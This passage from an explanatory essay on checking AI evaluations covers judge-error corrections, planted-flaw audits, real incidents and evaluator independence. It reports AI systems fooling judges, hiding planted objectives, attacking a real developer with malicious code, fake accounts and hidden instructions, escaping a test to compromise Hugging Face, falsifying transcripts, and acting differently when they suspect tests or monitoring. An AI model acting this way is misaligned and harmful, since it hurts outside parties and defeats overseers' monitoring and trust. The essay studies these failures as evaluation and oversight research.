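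Now suppose the developer trains the model to avoid being flagged, and the model learns to phrase harmful answers in ways the judge misses. The judge's sensitivity falls to 0.30, but 5 percent of the answers are still harmful. The judge flags 2.45 percent of the answers, and the correction with the old error rates gives 0.0145/0.59, or about 2.5 percent. The failure rate appears to have halved, though it hasn't changed. With the new sensitivity, the formula would again give 5 percent, but the developer can't measure the new sensitivity without new human labels.

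In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), an AI judge accepted more and more answers from models trained against it on school maths problems, while the models' accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell.

The correction can also fail when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

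Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for other models saves expensive labelling, but it can make a comparison between models less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from a set of biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval that excluded zero.

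The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Youden's *J*, the denominator of the formula, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing a correction. This measurement uses up some of the labels that sharing was supposed to save, and it may not be enough. On maths questions the two values of *J* were statistically indistinguishable, yet the shared correction still produced a clear difference between models that were almost equally accurate.

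Researchers sometimes have to assume that a judge's error rates also hold for kinds of data that humans haven't labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used error rates from 164 labelled pairs of reviewers' comments to correct a judge's verdicts on whether the comments in each of 65,704 pairs were similar. None of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, and the study calls the transfer of the error rates to such pairs "plausible but untested".

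### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It starts with the judge's average score and adds a correction from a sample that both people and the judge have scored:

estimate = average judge score + average of (human score − judge score) in the labelled sample.

In the example above, suppose people label 2,000 randomly chosen answers after the training. They find 100 harmful ones, while the judge flags 49 of the 2,000. The average difference is 51/2,000, or 2.55 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's overall rate of 2.45 percent gives 5 percent. Real samples would vary around these numbers. The correction works even though the model has learned to fool the judge, because the labelled sample includes answers that fool the judge.

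The method assumes that the labelled answers are an independently drawn random sample from the same population as the answers the judge scores alone. If people check only the answers that the judge flags, they never see the failures it misses, and the correction can only lower the estimate. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on AI evaluation assumes a sampling scheme fixed in advance, although newer versions of PPI let researchers use earlier labels to choose which answers to label next.

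Lee and colleagues compare what each correction assumes when the labels are old. Rogan-Gladen still works if the true failure rate has changed, provided the judge's error rates have not. PPI works only if the average difference between human and judge scores has stayed the same, and that difference can change when either the failure rate or the judge's error rates change. The table applies both methods to the running example, using labels from before each change.

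| What has changed since the labelling | True rate | Judge flags | Rogan-Gladen | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 3.95% | 5% | 5% |
| The model fails less often | 2% | 2.18% | 2% | 3.2% |
| The judge's sensitivity has halved | 5% | 2.45% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

Neither method is safe to use with old labels after someone has optimised a system against the judge. The correction, like the validation of a search engine's judge, is no longer valid once the systems change.

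*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) turns this into a routine. For each new system, evaluators label a small fresh sample and test whether the judge's average error after calibration is zero. If it isn't, they recalibrate the judge or decline to give an estimate. The experiments used GPT-5 in place of human raters, so they tested the statistical method but not how well it would work with human labels.

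### How many labels a judge can save

Because each new system needs fresh labels, the value of a judge depends on how many it can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the maximum for yes-or-no verdicts. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, then even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label can do the work of at most

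1/(1 − *ρ*²)

labels. A refined version of PPI reaches this limit by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts carry less information, and no other unbiased method using the same data can do better.

Their main theorem applies when the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it evaluates. In that case, *ρ*² is at most one half, and the judge can at most double the value of the human labels. A thousand labels and a million verdicts from the judge would give no more precision than two thousand labels alone.

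This limit applies even when a judge has high agreement with people. If a model answers correctly 95 percent of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with people 95 percent of the time but provides no information about which answers are wrong.

A judge that is weaker than the models it evaluates can rank them backwards. Suppose the judge answers 85 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its own answers are used as the key. Model A gets all of those right plus another 5 percent of the set, and model B gets everything A does plus another 5 percent. A model loses a point wherever it is right and the judge is wrong, so A scores 95 percent and B scores 90, although their true scores are 90 and 95.

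On the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain usually stayed below a factor of two, even when GPT-4 judged somewhat weaker models. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem does not apply when judging is substantially easier than the task. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20.

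The judge in the running example agrees with people 97 percent of the time and the model behaves well 95 percent of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply. Even so, each human label used with the judge's help is equivalent to only about 1.8 labels without it before the training, and 1.2 after. The judge helps even less when failures are rare. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, a judge with the original error rates makes each label equivalent to about 1.03 labels.

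Developers can do better by using the judge to choose which answers people check. In the rare-failure case, about 6 percent of the flagged answers would be harmful, compared with 0.1 percent of all answers. But the judge would still miss 40 percent of the harmful answers. To find those, people would have to search the unflagged answers, of which only about 1 in 2,500 is harmful. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by the judge's scores, and adding more elaborate corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

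The Rogan-Gladen correction can even give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. If people label 1,000 random answers in the original example, counting the failures among them gives a standard error of about 0.69 percentage points. Using the same labels only to measure the judge's error rates, then correcting its verdicts on an unlimited number of answers, gives about 0.78. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none would have improved on human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did improve on them.

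### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the National University of Singapore, compared corrections of this kind with a panel of judges. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and each model then judged whether every piece of feedback, including its own, was valid. People labelled all the feedback from six of the models and found that 86.5 to 95.4 percent of it was valid, depending on the model.

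The judges usually recognised more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Because so little of the feedback was invalid, their overall accuracy looked good. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges.

The researchers used each method to estimate what share of a model's feedback was valid. The worst estimate from a single judge was wrong by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points, partly because many verdicts were missing or badly formatted. Repairing some of those verdicts reduced the error to 4.8 points. A minority veto, which rejected feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges called it invalid, had a maximum error of 2.8 points.

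The last method applied the equation behind Rogan-Gladen to every pair of models. It used 196 observed approval rates to estimate 42 unknowns: the quality of each model's feedback and each judge's two error rates. Although it had far more observations than unknowns, its error was 15.8 points without human labels. As with Hui and Walter's two tests, agreement among judges could not reveal the mistakes they shared. Human labels for one dataset made the method as accurate as the veto, and labels for five reduced its error to 1.2 points.

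That comparison overstates the benefit of the correction. Each test fits the correction on five of the six labelled datasets and checks it on the sixth, so the 1.2 is the average of only six errors and the 2.8 is the largest of them. The quality of the feedback also varied little between models, so guessing that each model matches the average of the other five, without an AI judge, would give an average error of about 2.3 points. The correction roughly halves that error, which is useful but a smaller improvement than the drop from 17.6 suggests.

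The veto needs human labels too, because the researchers used them to choose the threshold of four votes. Labelling the feedback from five of the models took about 200 hours. The correction also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model, which was false in Fiedler's biology test. The correction worked here on models that had not been trained against these judges.

### When people disagree about the right label

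All these methods treat the human label as correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that many items have no single correct label. A rater may think both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonably describe a comment whose meaning depends on its context, but the form usually allows only one. If people tend to choose one label in such cases and the judge chooses the other, the judge will appear to make mistakes.

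Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every label they consider reasonable. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, and the judge they selected using the usual agreement measures performed 34 percent worse than the one they selected using their own approach. They also show that a developer generally cannot recover the full set of reasonable labels from forced choices, and so has to ask raters for it at the start or add an option such as "maybe".

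This objection applies to PPI. Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers are clearly harmful and another 4 percent are ambiguous. Depending on how raters settle the ambiguous ones, the harm rate based on human labels could be from 5 to 9 percent, and PPI would reproduce that rate. More labels from the same form would make the estimate more precise without resolving the ambiguity. The developer should report both ends of the range. The problem is much smaller for questions such as whether an answer gives the right drug dose.

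People and AI judges can also share a preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to remove judges' preference for longer text. On one set of summaries, human scores also rose strongly with length, and removing the preference made the judge worse at finding the summaries people rated highest. The longer summaries may have been better, or the raters may have had the same bias as the judge. The human scores can't be used to tell which, because their own reliability is in question.

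*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* proposes testing judges for consistency, which requires no human labels. In its test suite, SAGE, a judge compares six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. The first measure is how often the judge changes its verdict on which answer is better when the two swap places. The second is how many verdicts would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking. By the first measure, people were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs for complex questions.

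SAGE can show that a judge is unreliable, just as Regnault could reject mercury thermometers without knowing any true temperature. But a judge that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score on both of its measures. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found that two small models each gave the same score three times in a row to more than 90 percent of 300 answers, but their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340. The nine human raters agreed closely with one another, so inconsistency among them doesn't explain the low correlations.

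The evidence that SAGE tracks accuracy comes from 13 models, whose SAGE scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.89 with their results on two existing benchmarks. Those benchmarks rely on human labels, so SAGE still depends on human judgment, but at an earlier step. The correlation is strong enough to make SAGE a cheap way to discard bad judges, but it might not hold if developers trained judges to be consistent. SAGE also provides neither the error rates that Rogan-Gladen requires nor the human scores that PPI requires.

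### Whether calibration can remove the circularity

These methods test the claim in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that calibrating an AI judge cannot remove the circularity. The paper's central theorem assumes a system that treats every tool's output as an observation, whether the tool is a sensor or another language model. A well-designed evaluation does not have to treat outputs this way.

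By the paper's own definitions, a step adds support for a claim if it brings in new observations or new, independently established rules of inference, such as mathematical derivations. A random sample of human labels supplies new observations, and the Rogan-Gladen and PPI formulas are mathematical derivations. Calibrating a judge with human labels can therefore add support, by this standard, for a claim about a model's failure rate.

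The labels support individual verdicts too, though less strongly. Before the training in the running example, about 76 percent of the answers the judge flagged were harmful, compared with 2 percent of those it passed. People can rely on a judge with measured error rates in the same way they rely on imperfect medical tests, so the paper is too strict in classing any model-generated verdict as weak evidence. However, the measured rates apply only to answers like those in the sample, and the human labels must not simply repeat the judge's opinion. In the catalogue study, the labelling form showed raters the judge's verdict, which could have influenced them.

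The paper's claim is much stronger when "calibration" means comparing one model with another. *Who Drifted* (2026) calibrated a cheap judge against a more capable one. This removed the cheap judge's tendency to score generously, but its verbosity scores carried almost no information, and calibration could not add any. If the stronger judge had its own bias, the cheap one would have inherited it.

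Human labels can also make labels that no person has checked seem trustworthy. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories used to test a judge, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. The 15 human scores could reveal an error in that model's labelling only if the same kind of error appeared among those 15 directories.

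## Planted flaws, real incidents and outside evaluators as checks

Human labels can correct an AI judge only if people recognise a failure when they read it. They may never see the failure if the model behaves well whenever someone is watching, or if the harm happens on someone else's computer. Researchers therefore also plant known flaws, study what models have done to real people and companies, and let outside organisations inspect a developer's systems.

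### Models with a planted objective

In 2025 Anthropic ran an "auditing game", which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on documents about supposed faults in reward models, which score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these faults, and it also exploited the few they had left out. This suggested that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits. They also trained it not to reveal this goal.

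Four teams who knew nothing about the goal then investigated the model. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. This plausibly suggests that access matters, but the teams also differed in skill. Three successes in four tries are also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent.

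Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), a single agent found the hidden goal in 13 percent of its attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42 percent. AuditBench (2026) is a larger benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors that the model does not disclose when asked. Its developers tested an AI agent with different sets of auditing tools and found that some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent.

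A planted flaw is a good check because the researchers know the right answer before the audit starts. An auditor who declares the flawed model sound is wrong, whatever any judge thinks of the audit. Planted flaws can therefore refute the claim that an auditor reliably finds flaws of a certain kind. Researchers also need to include some unaltered models, since an auditor who reported a hidden goal in every model would find all the planted ones. LIGO's blind injections had this protection, because there might have been no injected signal to find.

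A clean audit is harder to interpret when nobody planted a flaw in the model. Suppose 10 percent of new models have a serious hidden flaw, and an auditor who finds 75 percent of planted flaws and never raises a false alarm finds nothing wrong with a new model. If the auditor is equally good at finding unplanned flaws, the chance that the model has one falls to 0.025/0.925, or 2.7 percent. If the auditor finds only 20 percent of unplanned flaws, the chance is still 8.2 percent, so the clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no serious flaw.

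Weber's critics had to argue that their pulses resembled gravitational waves, but they could at least calculate what a wave should do to a bar. Nobody has a comparable theory of what happens to a model when training goes wrong unexpectedly. AuditBench's results suggest that the method of planting matters, since flaws that models learned from documents were easier to find than those they learned from examples of the behavior. Tests of AI monitors have the same weakness. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), one monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 percent of artificial attacks, depending on how the researchers had generated them.

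### Claude Mythos 5 and a real developer

An unplanned flaw came to light in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model acted against real people and organisations outside the test.

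In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this happened. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet. Separately, they asked the model about the situation.

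After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 statements in its summary, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would hurt real people.

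This flaw differs from the one in the auditing game, where teams had to uncover a secret the model was keeping. Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked, then acted contrary to it. An auditor skilled at uncovering secrets could have interviewed it and found nothing wrong. One incident can't establish how most unplanned flaws behave, but an auditor's good record of finding hidden objectives would have been poor evidence that it could catch this flaw. Real incidents can also help researchers plant better flaws. After this one, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios that could provoke similar attacks and tested eight models on them.

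### What monitors had missed

An incident is independent of earlier tests. Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as simulated, but he was a real person regardless of any judge's score. A single incident can therefore refute the claim that a model would never act that way.

Several companies learned in 2026 that their checks had missed problems. In Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration gave internet access to models that were supposed to be isolated. The models broke into the production systems of three organisations, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had reported that its monitors caught more than 80 percent of the bad behaviour in its tests. But after analysing the break-ins, it concluded that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions, because the model's mistaken reasoning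 made them look justified.

OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 percent of its internal agents' activity went unmonitored. Its models then escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitors that read the agents' reasoning had not been running on those tests. The 0.1 percent figure could have been accurate, but the unmonitored part included unusually dangerous activity.

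People often discover such events only after the damage is done, because many monitors review an agent's records later rather than while it is working. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI now monitors its tests in real time and has tightened their access to the internet. Investigators also need complete records. When the evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, the agents had falsified part of the record.

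Incidents therefore provide poor estimates of how often models misbehave. The nine runs out of 43 at AISI are an exception because AISI knew the total number of runs, though the figure applies only to that test with the safeguards off. For models in everyday use, a developer learns of the failures that someone noticed and reported, so few reported incidents may mean a well-behaved model or weak monitoring.

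### Proofs, experiments and failures that happen once

In mathematics and laboratory science, people can check an AI model's work against outcomes without waiting for an accident. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, and the model's confident tone has no effect on the result. If a model writes a program to sort a list and proves that the result is always in order, the checker can verify the proof, so nobody has to trust the model. If a model designs a molecule to bind to a protein, a chemist can measure whether it binds.

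Few alignment properties can be checked by mathematical proof. To prove that a model never deceives its users, researchers would first need a mathematical definition of deception, including what users believe and what counts as misleading them. The proof would then have to cover billions of numbers that came from training, not from a programmer following a specification. Researchers can prove narrower statements about the software around a model, such as that an agent without a certain permission can never read a certain file. If the real system matches the one in the proof, these guarantees usefully limit what a misaligned model can do, but they don't show whether the model is misaligned.

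The nearest equivalent to a laboratory experiment is to release the model and see how it behaves. This is reasonable for a shopping assistant that sometimes recommends the wrong size, since customers complain and the company fixes the error. It is unacceptable for irreversible failures, such as a model seizing control of the systems people would need to shut it down.

Even a long record without such a failure would be weaker evidence than it seems. If the failure doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 percent confidence). To show that it happens less than once in 100,000 deployments, a developer would need about 300,000 deployments without one. The model would also have to stay the same throughout, but developers replace their models every few months and give each new one more to do.

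The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them as they work and requiring repeated authorisation. These measures limit the damage from an ordinary mistake, but they give less protection against a model that behaves well until it has enough access to do something serious, because such a model would pass all the early stages.

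### Models that suspect a test

Developers can't wait for the worst outcomes, so they have to rely on tests, and a test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. One of its findings is a particular problem for alignment tests. In a test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

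A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and a model that does believe it may still behave as it normally would. In the worst case, though, the effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of situations where it doesn't suspect a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, testers will see misbehavior in only 0.4 percent of them.

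A larger test helps less than its size suggests. If testers ran 500 such conversations and saw no bad behavior, they would ordinarily conclude that the failure rate was below about 0.6 percent. But if only the 20 unsuspicious conversations are informative, the failure rate in similar situations could be as high as 14 percent.

To correct for this, researchers would need to know how a model's behavior changes when it suspects that its situation is artificial. That suspicion can lead it to treat the situation as a game or to be on its best behavior. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets by reasoning that they were simulated. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that suspected a test of their *alignment* generally did not attack.

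Newer Anthropic models, especially Claude Opus 5.5, did better in the researchers' recreation of the incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues think test awareness may explain part of it. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation so often that they couldn't trust its results.

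Anthropic measures awareness differently, using a tool that examines the model's internal activity during automated audits and a judge model that scores how much awareness of being tested influenced its behavior. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The two measures aren't comparable, so 43 percent doesn't contradict 96 percent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because readers need the size of the effect more than the number of transcripts in which it occurred. The score also comes from an AI judge, so it needs its own independent check.

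Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's output includes a claim that it is in a simulation. This seems right, since some models also produce this claim when dealing with the real world. Good behavior deserves less weight when the output shows suspicion of a test, because a model trying to pass would behave the same way.

Researchers may also find it increasingly hard to tell when a model suspects that it is being tested. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning can also suspect a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

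Developers can also damage this evidence by accident. Charnock and colleagues describe an error at Anthropic that, in 8 percent of training episodes, made rewards depend partly on what a model wrote in its private notes. That could teach a model to write notes that earn rewards, even if they don't reflect what it is doing.

LIGO's engineers only had to hide from the analysts that a laser, rather than a gravitational wave, was pushing the mirror. In an alignment test, the developer also has to hide the test from the model, which may be able to guess that it is being tested.

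### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims without sharing its interest in the answer. Until 2026, they mostly tested models through the same kind of access as customers, so they couldn't see how a company monitored its own agents. In March, one staff member from METR, a nonprofit, spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of its monitoring. The exercise showed that the monitors had missed some kinds of activity entirely. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident.

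In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. The terms had been weaker for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the company's account of misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to block publication. They state that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed.

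OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR reported its first results under this kind of access in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's own staff could have raised the same doubt, but the public would have had less reason to expect to hear about it.

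Readers still have to take much of this on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help its competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether they affected its findings, which is much better than silent editing. But an outside scientist who disagreed with METR could not examine that evidence the way Weber's critics examined his tapes.

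### AEF-1 and Joe Bak-Coleman's criticism

Evaluators have tried to define independence themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist for disclosing conflicts of interest. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, adds conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. Under the letter's terms, these evaluators should not be owned by an AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. They should also have protection from retaliation and secure funding, so that an unflattering report doesn't put them out of business.

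The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that this is enough. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces the money and staff that connect AI companies, their wealthy investors, the charities those investors fund, and the evaluators those charities support. He asks whether anyone would accept such an arrangement from oil or tobacco companies. People involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1 in response.

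Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the standard's checklist covers whether evaluators *currently* work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or are about to. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the October assessment, yet the answer on the checklist was "No". Scientific journals often ask about several past years; one he cites asks about the previous four. The standard also forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly forbid a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI, although the public announcements don't indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

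Bak-Coleman is right about the gaps, and they would be easy to close. His examples are weaker evidence of what the standard allows, because AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and his source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, where readers could also have found them. The ties also don't show that any finding was biased. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would not have written METR's comment on the early-warning threshold, though one mildly unwelcome finding is weak evidence of independence.

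The ties could matter even if everyone involved is honest, because people who trained in the same few organisations may share assumptions about which risks are serious and which tests are convincing. In its letter, the forum asks companies to bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. That would help with shared assumptions, whereas stricter rules about shares and salaries would not.

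### Separate organisations with the same instruments

An evaluator can be independent of a company and still use its methods. AISI, a government body, has no stake in Anthropic, but its researchers simulated the internet for Mythos 5 with their own version of Petri, the auditing tool used in Anthropic's studies. If something about Petri's simulations makes models suspicious, both organizations could see the same misleadingly good behavior. The two organizations also discussed their findings while investigating the incident, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

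The amount of material makes this problem hard to avoid. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, more than people could read in six days. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000. Charnock and colleagues describe those agents as often unreliable. An outside evaluator that uses Claude to search Claude's transcripts may share Claude's blind spots, even if the evaluator carefully avoids conflicts of interest.

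Conversely, a company's own staff could use an independent method, such as planting a flaw or comparing a model's predictions with laboratory results, and get a result that no AI judge had influenced. But the staff themselves would not be independent, so outsiders would have to trust them to publish a bad result. An outside evaluator could also make its method independent by choosing transcripts at random, having people read them before any AI model does, and planting known failures among the remaining transcripts to measure how many its AI agents miss.
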